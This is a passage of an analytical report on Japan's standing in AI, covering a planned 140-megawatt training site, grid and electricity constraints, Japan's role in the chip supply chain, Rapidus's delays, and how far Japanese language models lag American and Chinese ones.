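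Fugaku's successor fares worse by the same calculation. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year until the middle of 2030, the machine's 150,000 H100-equivalents will be about as large a share of it as ABCI 3.0's 6,128 chips are now. Growth may well slow before then, since it is limited by the supply of money and electricity. Still, whatever its value to science, a public machine that takes five years to develop is a poor way to gain rank in a field that moves this fast.

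Noetra's funding could cause further delay. Tom's Hardware reports, citing Asia Times, that the wider project has 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for its first year and could get up to 1 trillion yen over five years, but that funding after the second year depends on annual reviews. The site would open at about the time those reviews begin. A new government or a disappointing first model could leave Noetra with less money than it planned for. The site's price is also not public, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*.

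Other Japanese developers would benefit in two ways. According to Nvidia's announcement, Noetra will make the trained weights of its models widely available to domestic developers and companies. Organisations across Japan will also get access to the computing environment as the site expands, though the announcement is much vaguer about this. The weights would help firms that want to adapt a model, but a laboratory that wants to train a rival to Noetra's model needs time on the chips, and the best public funding may have gone to Noetra.

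### Electricity

Noetra would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously at 140 megawatts. Japan generates around 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, so one such site would add about 0.1 percent to national demand. The country can generate that much electricity, but delivering it to a given site by a given date is difficult.

A company that wants a large connection applies to the regional grid operator, which checks whether the nearest lines and substations have room. If not, the operator must design new equipment, obtain land and build it, and the company usually pays part of the cost. Around Tokyo this can take five years or more, and in the busiest districts operators have quoted waits of up to ten years. Some developers lengthen the queue by reserving capacity for projects they may never build. The grid companies have begun to publish "welcome zone" maps showing where a large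 customer can connect quickly.

SpaceX largely avoided this wait. It began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had about 278,000 H100-equivalents running eight months later, using gas turbines it had installed just across the state border in Mississippi. A Japanese developer would find this hard to copy, because Japan imports nearly all its gas by ship and has no national pipeline network to carry it inland. Japan loses more time before construction starts than during it. Noetra's construction period of 14 months is not especially long. Epoch finds that buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, although Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders can deliver 100 megawatts in 12 months.

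More than four fifths of Japan's data centre space is in the Tokyo and Osaka regions, because customers and network hubs are there and banks want their backup systems close enough to copy every transaction immediately. Both regions have little flat land with firm ground and a high-capacity power line. Inzai, a city on a plateau east of Tokyo with a low risk of flooding, has therefore attracted many data centres, including Google's. In Sakai, an abandoned factory appealed to developers because it already had heavy electrical equipment.

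Moving electricity to these regions from elsewhere is harder than in most rich countries. Eastern Japan runs at 50 hertz and western Japan at 60, because in the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators and Osaka bought American ones. The stations that convert between the two frequencies can carry only 2.1 gigawatts, which the grid companies are raising to 3. The link between Hokkaido, the windy northern island, and the main island carries 0.9 gigawatts, all of which could be used by one site the size of Colossus 2.

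Power is also expensive. Japanese industry pays roughly twice the American price per kilowatt-hour, mainly because about two thirds of Japan's electricity comes from coal, gas and oil, almost all of it imported. At 20 yen per kilowatt-hour, Noetra's bill would be about 25 billion yen ($150 million) a year. Halving the price would save about $75 million a year. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, the site itself would cost $4 billion to $5 billion, most of it for chips that lose their value within a few years. If the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for two months wastes about as much money as a year's electricity costs. For training, delays in connecting to the grid therefore hurt Japan more than high electricity prices do. Prices matter more to companies that sell inference, because their customers can often send the work to cheaper countries.

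Imported fuel is a security risk as well as an expense, even for data centres that have Japanese owners and run Japanese models. Japan buys most of its liquefied natural gas from Australia and other suppliers outside the Gulf, but it stores only a few weeks' supply, and a crisis anywhere raises the price for every buyer. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch judged that a long disruption in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction but probably wouldn't stop the growth of compute.

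Nuclear reactors reduce that dependence. Japan shut down its whole fleet after the 2011 Fukushima accident and had restarted 15 reactors by early 2026. Thirteen of them are in the west, including seven owned by Kansai Electric, which supplies Osaka. Tokyo's utility did not restart its first, unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, until January 2026. That unit produces 1,356 megawatts, enough for nine or ten Noetra sites, but Colossus 2 alone may draw about 1,300 megawatts including cooling. A Japanese site in the class of the largest American ones would therefore need the output of a large reactor, and households and factories around Tokyo already need the power from this one.

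The government's main response is to build data centres where power is available. In the July plan, the Cabinet Office calls for "Watt-Bit Collaboration", the joint planning of electricity and communications networks, and for using "GX (green transformation) Strategic Areas" to steer data centres to suitable places. It also calls for regular reviews of electricity demand forecasts. The reasoning is that data is cheaper to transmit than electricity. A fibre cable can carry a data centre's traffic from Hokkaido to Tokyo in about five thousandths of a second, whereas a new high-voltage line over the same distance would be very expensive and take a decade to build. SoftBank is taking this approach at Tomakomai in Hokkaido, where it plans to use local renewable power, starting with 50 megawatts and expanding to more than 300.

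The policy suits AI training and chatbots better than work that needs near-instant responses. Training can happen anywhere because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer, and a chatbot's user won't notice a delay of a few thousandths of a second. Such delays do matter to banks that keep synchronised copies of their records and to factories whose machines need a response at once, so these customers will go on competing for connections near the big cities. Remote sites also need new fibre, staff and substations, so they may shorten the queue without removing it. Noetra, which mainly wants to train models, is the kind of customer that could move. Nvidia's announcement named no location for its site.

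## The chips Japan supplies and the chips it must buy

Noetra's 27,500 Rubin chips will be an American design, made in Taiwan with memory mostly from South Korea. Japanese firms will have contributed at nearly every stage of production, from the silicon to the machine that tests the finished chip, but no Japanese company could sell Noetra a comparable chip.

### From the design to the server

Nvidia's engineers write a description of a chip's circuits, and software turns it into a layout of hundreds of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. American companies dominate both the design of AI chips and the software used to design them. Nvidia's main rivals are Google, AMD and Amazon, while Synopsys and Cadence sell most of the design software. Japanese firms have almost no share of the market for data-centre AI chips.

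The layout goes onto plates called masks, which work like stencils. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and two Japanese glassmakers, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all the blank plates for it. Wafer makers melt very pure silicon, pull a single crystal out of it and slice the crystal into discs 300 millimetres across. Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, both Japanese, make about half of the world's wafers. Their share was somewhat higher a decade ago, and new Chinese wafer makers are now winning orders from Chinese factories that used to buy abroad.

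At the chip factory, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that changes where light hits it. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and JSR make around 90% of the world's photoresist. Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the coating machines, including all of those used with EUV scanners. The scanner, which projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer, comes from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes EUV scanners. Japan has lost the most ground in scanners. Nikon and Canon led the world until the 1990s and now sell mainly older types.

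An etching machine then cuts the pattern into the wafer with ionised gas, and other machines lay down films a few atoms thick. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, over three months or more. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in this equipment, and Tokyo Electron has perhaps a quarter of the etching market.

High-bandwidth memory comes from separate factories that stack layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK hynix of South Korea sold more than half of it in 2025, while Samsung and the American company Micron sold about a fifth each. Japan has had no large DRAM maker of its own since Elpida went bankrupt in 2012.

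To assemble a Rubin, TSMC grinds the wafers thin, cuts them into pieces called dies, and sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on a base that connects them. Disco, a Tokyo company, makes most of the saws and grinders. The assembly then goes onto a substrate, a small, dense circuit board with an insulating film between its layers. Ajinomoto, a food company, makes more than 95% of that film for high-performance chips. Finally, a tester, most often made by Advantest of Tokyo, runs signals through each chip to find faulty ones. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build most of the servers.

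| Step | Leading companies | Share of Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, Google, AMD | almost none |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | about 50% |
| Blank plates for EUV masks | Hoya, AGC | nearly all |
| Photoresist | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu | about 90% |
| Coating machines | Tokyo Electron | about 90% |
| EUV scanners | ASML | none |
| Etching machines | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | 25–35% |
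| Most advanced production | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | none in volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | none |
| Saws and grinders | Disco | 70–80% |
| Packaging film | Ajinomoto | more than 95% |
| Test machines | Advantest, Teradyne | more than 50% |

These shares are rounded industry estimates, mostly for 2023 to 2025. Japan's share of all chipmaking equipment has fallen from about a third in the late 2010s to closer to a quarter. Part of that decline can be explained without any failure by Japanese firms, because chipmakers spend more of their budgets on EUV scanners, at around $200 million each, which leaves a smaller share for most other suppliers. The rise of Chinese equipment makers is a bigger worry, because China is the largest market for Japanese machines.

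Japan's market share is highest in small markets. The world spends only a few billion dollars a year on photoresist, while Nvidia's yearly sales are well over $100 billion. So Japan earns little from the AI boom compared with the United States, Taiwan or South Korea, even though chip factories can't make chips without photoresist.

### Rapidus

The Japanese government wants the country to make advanced chips again, as well as supplying those who do. Its main bet is Rapidus, which eight companies including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank founded in 2022. Japanese firms had stopped advancing at around 40 nanometres, a generation of chips from the late 2000s. Rapidus is going straight to 2 nanometres, the newest generation in volume production. (These names no longer measure any part of the chip.)

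The process comes from IBM. Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn it, then opened a pilot line at Chitose, on Hokkaido, in April 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026). The process makes gate-all-around transistors, in which the electrode that controls the current surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Prototypes worked as expected in July 2025.

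The next step was SRAM, the small, fast memory built into a processor. A few good transistors are weak evidence that a factory can make chips, because each SRAM cell normally needs six closely matched transistors and an advanced chip has hundreds of millions of cells. If one cell in a million failed, a chip with 300 million cells would have 300 faults, possibly more than its spare cells could replace.

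Rapidus needed a stable SRAM process by the summer of 2026 but missed that date and was at least several months behind, according to people familiar with the project cited in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also reported that the transistors worked but the memory cells did not yet. Rapidus replied that its research details were confidential and that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

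Three weeks later, on December 3, Rapidus kept that date for some chips and postponed the rest to the year ending March 2029 or later, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网科技 in *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). Which chips are delayed depends on the process design kit, the rules and component models that a customer needs to design a chip for a particular factory. Rapidus had planned to issue two kits in fiscal 2026, according to Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026), which draws on Nikkei. It now expects to deliver the standard kit, for cars and robots, in early 2027 and the high-performance kit, for AI data centres, around 2028.

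Rapidus blames the delay of its hardest chips on its customers' rising demands. That is plausible, since AI designs have changed quickly, but Rapidus had no working SRAM in November and would probably have had to delay those chips anyway. The chips still on schedule suit the government's interest in physical AI, but they will probably come in limited volumes, and the large orders Rapidus needs are mostly for the chips it has postponed.

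Rapidus has published no figure for its yield, the share of chips that work. For comparison, TrendForce cites industry sources who put Samsung's yield at 2 nanometres at 55–60%. Large AI chips are much harder. If defects land on the wafer at random, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose that 60% is the yield for a phone chip of one square centimetre. A die of eight square centimetres, typical for AI, would then have a yield of 0.6⁸, or about 2%. Designers avoid most of that loss by building in spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, but the formula shows why chipmakers usually begin a new process with small chips.

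Yield also limits how much Rapidus can gain from low prices. Rapidus plans to charge about $20,000 a wafer, according to *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026). If TSMC charges the commonly reported $30,000, each working chip from Rapidus would be cheaper only with a yield more than two thirds of TSMC's.

As of July 2026, more than 60 companies were in talks with Rapidus and about ten had preliminary quotes, but none had signed a volume agreement. Canon has ordered image-processing chips for its cameras, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). Both can be true if Canon's order is small or has no fixed volume. Rapidus planned to start at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year. A half-empty factory costs nearly as much in buildings and machines as a full one, so the lack of a large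 customer is as dangerous as the technical delay.

The government is unlikely to let Rapidus fail soon. It plans about 2.9 trillion yen of support in total and is already the largest shareholder. Tom's Hardware reports that the government's shares carry about 11.5% of the votes but convert to roughly 60% if the company's performance deteriorates, and that the government can veto share transfers and technology partnerships. Stable production at 2 nanometres may cost 5 trillion yen, and private investors have so far supplied only a small part of that. In October the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, promised to keep supporting Rapidus until it could pay its own way.

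TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025. Rapidus's standard chips will therefore be about two years behind if they arrive on time, and its AI chips at least two and a half. TrendForce reports that Rapidus plans 1.4-nanometre production around 2029 and hopes to be only six months behind TSMC at 1 nanometre. To narrow the gap that far, Rapidus would have to learn much faster than TSMC for several years.

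Rapidus's work on packaging has gone better. At a Seiko Epson plant near its factory, the company built a prototype of the wiring layer that connects dies on a square panel 600 millimetres across, which it calls an industry first (Rapidus, 2026). The panel has about five times the area of a round wafer and wastes less space at the edges, so it could hold many more of the large assemblies that AI chips need. If the method works in mass production, Rapidus could package dies from other factories even while its own chipmaking process is behind schedule.

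### TSMC in Kumamoto and Micron in Hiroshima

Foreign companies will probably mass-produce advanced AI parts in Japan before Rapidus does. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, opened in December 2024 to make older kinds of chips for cars, cameras and industry. TSMC owns most of the subsidiary that runs the plant, and Sony, Denso and Toyota hold minority stakes.

The plans for the second plant have changed several times. When Toyota and the other partners announced it, they expected it to open by the end of 2027. TSMC later switched the plan to 3 nanometres, the generation Nvidia uses for Rubin. On October 16, 2026, METI approved the new plan, with production to start in December 2028. According to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), the first phase will process 6,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres, while the old plan was for 48,000 wafers of simpler chips.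 METI attributes the cut to the new chips' higher performance, and TSMC intends to add capacity if Japan adds subsidies.

In March, Taiwan's government had approved 15,000 wafers a month for the same plant, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). Most likely, 15,000 is the ceiling and 6,000 is what TSMC will build on present terms, so TSMC can use the difference in bargaining.

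Even 6,000 wafers a month is a lot of chips. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size that a scanner can print, and each Rubin uses two. If 60% of the dies are usable, one wafer is enough for 18 Rubins, and Noetra's whole order needs

27,500 ÷ 18 ≈ 1,530 wafers

or about eight days of the plant's output. But making wafers in Kumamoto wouldn't give Noetra its chips. Nvidia decides where TSMC makes its dies and who gets the finished product, TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, and the order would also need 220,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

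Kumamoto also comes late in TSMC's schedule. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that a new Taiwanese plant will start in the first half of 2028, and TSMC expects 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2027. The first Kumamoto plant is moving away from advanced chips. Under the plan METI approved in October, TSMC will drop the 12- to 16-nanometre generations there and make only 22- to 28-nanometre chips, at 45,000 wafers a month instead of 55,000.

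TSMC's presence has still helped. *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports sharp rises in production, investment and hiring, though local companies have won only a limited share of the spending. TSMC is also expanding its work in Japan on packaging, chip design and image sensors (Wang, 2026, *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*). This work could matter more to Japan in the long run than the wafers, because it trains people in steps where the country is weak.

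Micron bought the bankrupt Elpida in 2013 and makes some of its most advanced DRAM at Elpida's old plant in Hiroshima. In late 2025 it was planning to spend 1.5 trillion yen to produce high-bandwidth memory there, with up to 500 billion yen from METI and first shipments around 2028. Japan would then make a part of the AI chip that only three companies produce in large quantities. But Micron, an American company, would decide which customers to supply in a shortage.

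### Japanese designs

The best-established Japanese AI chips are the MN-Core series from Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that has run its own computing clusters on them for several years. They are efficient at some kinds of work but sell in tiny numbers compared with Nvidia's. This is partly because most AI developers write for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and a new chip needs years of work on its software tools before they will switch to it.

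Fujitsu and IBM Japan are developing AI chips with up to 58.5 billion and 17.5 billion yen respectively from NEDO, a state body that funds industrial research. TrendForce reports that both plan to use 2-nanometre-class processes and will probably have Rapidus make the chips. It also cites a report that Fujitsu's neural processing unit, a chip specialised for AI calculations, will use the 1.4-nanometre process, which would put production in about 2029. In a third project, Rapidus is working with Tenstorrent, a Canadian start-up, on a chip for devices outside data centres. In July 2026 the American company Qualcomm was considering buying Tenstorrent, so one of the few foreign partners in Japan's design effort may soon belong to a much larger company with its own priorities.

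SoftBank owns most of Arm, the British company whose processor designs are used in nearly all smartphones. Arm also licenses its technology to Nvidia, and the processors that accompany Noetra's Rubin chips use it. By ownership, Arm gives Japan its strongest position in chip design by far. But Arm's engineers work mainly in Britain, the United States and India, and American and British export rules apply to much of what they produce.

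### How the United States and China differ

The United States leads in AI but makes few of its most advanced chips at home. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) cites a forecast by Taiwan's economy ministry that Taiwan will have about 85% of production below 5 nanometres in 2030 and the United States 15%, shifting to 80% and 20% by 2036. The forecast shows no share for Japan, perhaps because Kumamoto's 3-nanometre output is too small to register.

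American companies are trying to reduce this dependence. EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) reports that TSMC announced a further $100 billion commitment in July. But the United States reached first place in AI without those plants, because its companies own the designs and place the largest orders. Taiwan makes nearly all the best chips but ranks well below the United States in AI. One successful chip designer would probably raise Japan's rank more than another factory would.

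China is making its own AI chips. American export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country since October 2022. Huawei designs Ascend chips, and SMIC, a company in Shanghai, makes most of them. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV scanner to China, so SMIC uses older scanners, which require extra steps and lower the yield.

Huawei's roadmap rates the Ascend 950, its chip for 2026, at one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about half the speed of an H100 and one seventeenth that of a Rubin. To match Noetra's order in peak speed, Huawei would need

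27,500 × 17.5 ÷ 1 ≈ 481,000 chips

According to press reports in 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its earlier 910C chips in 2026. Huawei's chips also use far more electricity to do the same work, as they do at Horinger.

China uses a great deal of extra electricity and money because of these weaknesses, but no foreign government can stop Huawei from selling to Chinese laboratories the way Washington could stop Nvidia from selling to Japanese ones.

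### Whether supply strength gives bargaining power

The Cabinet Office's July plan aims to make Japan "more indispensable than ever" in semiconductors, equipment and materials. The hope is that countries that need Japanese materials will hesitate to cut Japan off from other goods. This can work only if a buyer's stocks would run out before it could replace the Japanese product, and if Japan could bear the consequences of withholding that product.

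Buyers need a long time to replace some products. A chipmaker that changes its photoresist must adjust the exposure and etching steps around it, then run test wafers for months, because a slight change in chemistry can ruin the finest lines. Requalifying a resist or a wafer typically takes six months to two years. A new maker of EUV coating machines would need longer, since its equipment must work with ASML's scanner without slowing it down.

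Earthquakes have shown how concentrated this supply is. The earthquake of March 2011 stopped two plants in north-eastern Japan that together made about a quarter of the world's wafers. Chipmakers relied on their stocks and on other plants until production recovered over the following months. In the summer of 2026 another earthquake interrupted TSMC's first Kumamoto plant, which was back to normal by early August (Chiang, 2026, *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations*). Tokyo Electron builds its coating machines in the same prefecture, so a worse earthquake there could delay new EUV lines worldwide.

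Japan has deliberately tested its leverage once. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened licensing for exports of three chemicals to South Korea, including EUV photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning. Japan did not get a settlement on its terms, and no South Korean chip factory stopped for lack of the chemicals. South Korean manufacturers began replacing Japanese hydrogen fluoride within months, and Japan's sales of it to South Korea fell by about 85% between 2018 and 2020.

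EUV photoresist was much harder to replace. South Korea's Dongjin Semichem took about two and a half years to develop one that passed Samsung's tests, and Samsung kept buying most of its resist from Japanese companies. Some of that resist came from a JSR joint venture in Belgium, which was not subject to Japanese export licensing. Japan restored normal licensing in March 2023, but its hydrogen fluoride makers have not won back the customers they lost because of the restrictions. The restrictions also gave South Korea a reason to subsidise substitutes for everything else on the list.

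The evidence from China is more mixed. In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, after the United States had asked it to join its controls. The request shows that Japan has some leverage, since American controls would have been much weaker if Tokyo Electron had filled the orders that Applied Materials and Lam had to refuse. In December 2024 the United States exempted Japan from a new rule on foreign-made equipment because Japan had its own controls. But Chinese factories bought so many older Japanese machines that China accounted for nearly half of Tokyo Electron's sales in mid-2024, and the Chinese government paid local firms to develop replacements. Japan's controls have probably slowed Huawei, though the Dutch ban on selling EUV scanners to China did more.

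China can retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials. The Liberal Democratic Party of Japan acknowledges that the country's chip suppliers still depend on imported raw materials and some imported parts. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motor magnets and several chipmaking products. One of them, yttrium, protects the inside of etching machines from the gas that cuts the wafer. China also makes nearly all of the world's primary gallium and supplies much of the raw material Japan uses to make hydrogen fluoride.

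China held up rare earth shipments to Japan for about two months in 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. Japan responded by stockpiling, recycling and investing in Lynas, an Australian miner, and over most of a decade it reduced China's share of its supply from around 90% to about 60%. For heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, Japan still depended almost entirely on China until Lynas began separating small amounts in 2025.

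In January 2026, after Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they would strengthen Japan's armed forces. A day later it opened an anti-dumping case against Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit silicon films. The Chinese government thus targeted a chip material it thought it could do without, and kept rare earths as a threat. A robot maker, which is likely to be Japanese, would have to stop production without rare-earth magnets, just as a chip factory would without photoresist.

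Japan's leverage is hardest to use against the countries whose AI chips it needs most. Suppose the United States limited sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips to Japan, and Japan responded by withholding photoresist from the factories that make them. Those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, which had done nothing to provoke Japan, and the shortage would also stop production of the chips Japan could still buy. Japanese suppliers would lose their best customers. The United States could wait a while, because its existing data centres would keep running. Japan's would too, but without new chips its share of the world's compute would fall by more than half in a year.

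The United States is unlikely to cut off Japan's access to AI chips, but it has already written rules for that access once. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a system that gave Japan and 17 other favoured partners almost unlimited access to AI chips and set quotas for most other countries. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, before the main parts took effect. Japan did well under both policies but had no formal say in either. Its position as a materials supplier would have given it at most a good argument in private talks.

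## Japanese AI models against the best American and Chinese ones

The best language models made in Japan are roughly a year and a half to two years behind the best American ones in general ability. Japanese developers do better in a few specialities, above all translation. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind the American ones, even though China cannot buy the Nvidia chips that Japan can. Access to good chips therefore explains little of Japan's gap.

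### From scratch or on a foreign base

A developer who trains a language model from scratch begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text across trillions of words and gains nearly all its knowledge. In post-training, the developer uses examples and rewards to teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and reason through problems.

Downloading an open-weight model, continuing its pretraining on Japanese text and redoing the post-training costs much less than training one from scratch. The result can be very good because it builds on the original developer's training, but it also inherits the original model's gaps. If that developer stops publishing its weights, the Japanese company will need a different base for its next version.

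The Japanese government counts some models as domestic even if they were built on foreign models or with foreign companies. In March 2026 the Digital Agency chose seven domestic models for trials in GENAI, the government's in-house system. NTT Data, NEC, SoftBank and Preferred Networks offered models trained from scratch in Japan. But KDDI's candidate came from its subsidiary ELYZA, which had adapted Meta's Llama 3.1, and Fujitsu had developed its Takane model with Cohere, a Canadian company.

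| Developer | Model | Parameters | Release | Availability | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Sarashina3 (six models) | – | by July 2026 | online service | probably its own |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 3 Translate | 31 billion | October 2026 | open weights | its own |
| NTT | tsuzumi 2 | 30 billion | October 2025 | sold to companies | its own |
| NEC | cotomi v3 | – | by March 2026 | sold to companies | its own |
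| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 3.0 | 671 billion | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | DeepSeek V3 (China) |
| Sakana AI | Namazu Small | 30 billion | November 2026 | weights not public | Nemotron 3 Nano (United States) |
| LLM-jp | LLM-jp-4.1 | 8.6, 32 and 33.2 billion | September 2026 | Apache 2.0 | its own |

Apache 2.0 is a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

### The main developers

SoftBank has trained the largest Japanese models from scratch. Its subsidiary SB Intuitions (2024) released Sarashina2-8x70B, with 400 billion parameters, in November 2024, and later finished a model with 460 billion. Sarashina2-8x70B is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into parts and uses only some of them for each word, which reduces the computation needed to run the model.

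SoftBank's commercial models are smaller. In November 2025, SoftBank (2025) began selling access to Sarashina mini, a lighter model based on its work on the 460-billion-parameter one. By July 2026, SB Intuitions (2026) was describing the Sarashina3 series in a student recruitment notice as its latest release. The company opened a free trial of six Sarashina3 models on October 13, 林 (2026) reported in *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも*. One writes and converses, another handles simple tasks in bulk, and the others search documents, rank search results, check text for safety, and translate between Japanese and English. SoftBank seems to have moved from one very large model to a set of cheap tools for businesses.

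SoftBank (2026) planned to offer Sarashina from June 2026 to customers including local governments and companies that want to keep their data in Japan. The model would run in SoftBank's own data centres on a cloud platform powered by Oracle's Alloy, so even one of the most Japanese of these models would rely partly on American software.

The LLM-jp project at the National Institute of Informatics, a state research institute, is more important for research than for business. It released LLM-jp-4.1 on September 28, 2026. *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the institute post-trained it on about 35 billion tokens (units of text, usually words or parts of words), three times as many as for the previous series. The institute also published the post-training data, which few companies do, so other researchers can study and reuse its methods.

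LLM-jp-4.1 is the project's first series capable of tool calling, in which the model calls another program to run a search or a calculation and then uses the result. OpenAI introduced this in June 2023, 39 months before LLM-jp. A research project has little reason to rush to add such features, but tool calling is essential for agents.

Preferred Networks, the Tokyo company that designs the MN-Core chips, also trains models from scratch. It released PLaMo 3 Translate on October 7, 2026, and published the weights by early November. The model can translate 53 languages, while its predecessor handled only Japanese and English.

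NTT's tsuzumi 2 runs on a single AI chip, and the company sells it mainly to organisations that want to keep their documents on their own servers. NEC sells its cotomi models to a similar market. Neither company is trying to match the largest American models. A bank or a city hall may find a model that runs on one of its own machines more useful than a more capable one in another company's cloud.

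Rakuten instead built Japan's largest open model, Rakuten AI 3.0, a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The company developed it with support from METI's GENIAC programme by adding Japanese training to DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. DeepSeek's licence allowed this, but Rakuten's announcement credited the open-source community without naming DeepSeek. Users found out soon after the release from the model's configuration file.

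### Sakana AI's change of course

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2023, avoided pretraining for its first three years. In a symposium report by Sakana AI (2026), its chief executive, David Ha, describes three pillars of AI sovereignty: pretraining, post-training to suit Japanese values, and "orchestration" (combining the world's leading models with one's own). The company already had products for post-training and orchestration. Faisal (2026), in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*, reports that its Namazu models adapt open models from Meta and DeepSeek and that its Fugu system combines language models from other laboratories.

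Fugu can score very well, but its scores mostly reflect the abilities of the foreign models it calls. If the developers of those models withdrew access, Fugu would be only as good as the models it could still call.

Sakana AI went beyond ordinary fine-tuning to make Namazu Small (November 25, 2026). It started with the pretrained version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, continued the pretraining, and did all the post-training itself. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) compares the model with two finished Nvidia models on 25 tests. Namazu Small had a higher average score than Nemotron 3 Super, which has four times as many parameters. The weights are not public, but Sakana AI plans to let companies run the model on their own machines.

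In October Sakana AI announced that it would also begin pretraining a series of models, provisionally called Sawara. If work goes well, it will release a small version in spring 2027, and a larger one should follow later that year (杨, 2026, *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产*). Ha says the company is starting now because training from scratch has become affordable for a company of its size. He told TechCrunch, as cited by Faisal, that manufacturing and physical AI were the long-term aim. Sawara would be the newest Japanese model family trained from scratch, but it was still a plan in November 2026.

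### The gap in months

It is hard to know what a difference of ten points on a benchmark means, so analysts often convert it to time:

lag = release date of the model − release date of the first leading model with at least the same score

*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. Record-setting open models have lagged by between 2.2 months, for China's DeepSeek V4 Pro against Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and 9.8 months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for 2026 on its own index.

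The best recent Japanese result on a widely used international test is probably Namazu Small's on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts by searching the web. It scored 73.5, according to *Sakana's 30B Namazu Small Beats Nvidia's 120B Nemotron Super on 25 Benchmarks* (Faisal, 2026). The first leading American model to score higher was GPT-5.2 Pro, with 77.9. OpenAI released it on December 11, 2025, eleven and a half months before Namazu Small came out. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, passed 73.5 in January 2026.

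That lag understates how far Japan is behind, because BrowseComp measures the search routine around a model as well as the model itself. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 74.9 with a routine that cleared old search results from its working memory, and 60.6 without it. On SimpleQA Verified, where a model must answer factual questions from memory, Namazu Small scored 6.8. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scored 23.5 on the original version of that test, so the lag in factual recall is more than 32 months. A model with 30 billion parameters has little room to store facts, but this weakness matters less when it can look them up.

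General ability lies somewhere between these two results. None of the Japanese models has a prominent score on the Artificial Analysis index, but a related model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, scored 36 when it was released in March 2026, close to OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. Namazu Small beat Nemotron 3 Super by 60.1 to 56.2 on Sakana AI's 25 tests. If Namazu Small and Nemotron 3 Super are about equally capable overall, Namazu Small is roughly where OpenAI was 19 months ago.

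The same estimate can be made for Rakuten AI 3.0, which is built on DeepSeek V3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus. If Rakuten's additional training left the model's general ability about the same, it was 24 months behind when it came out.

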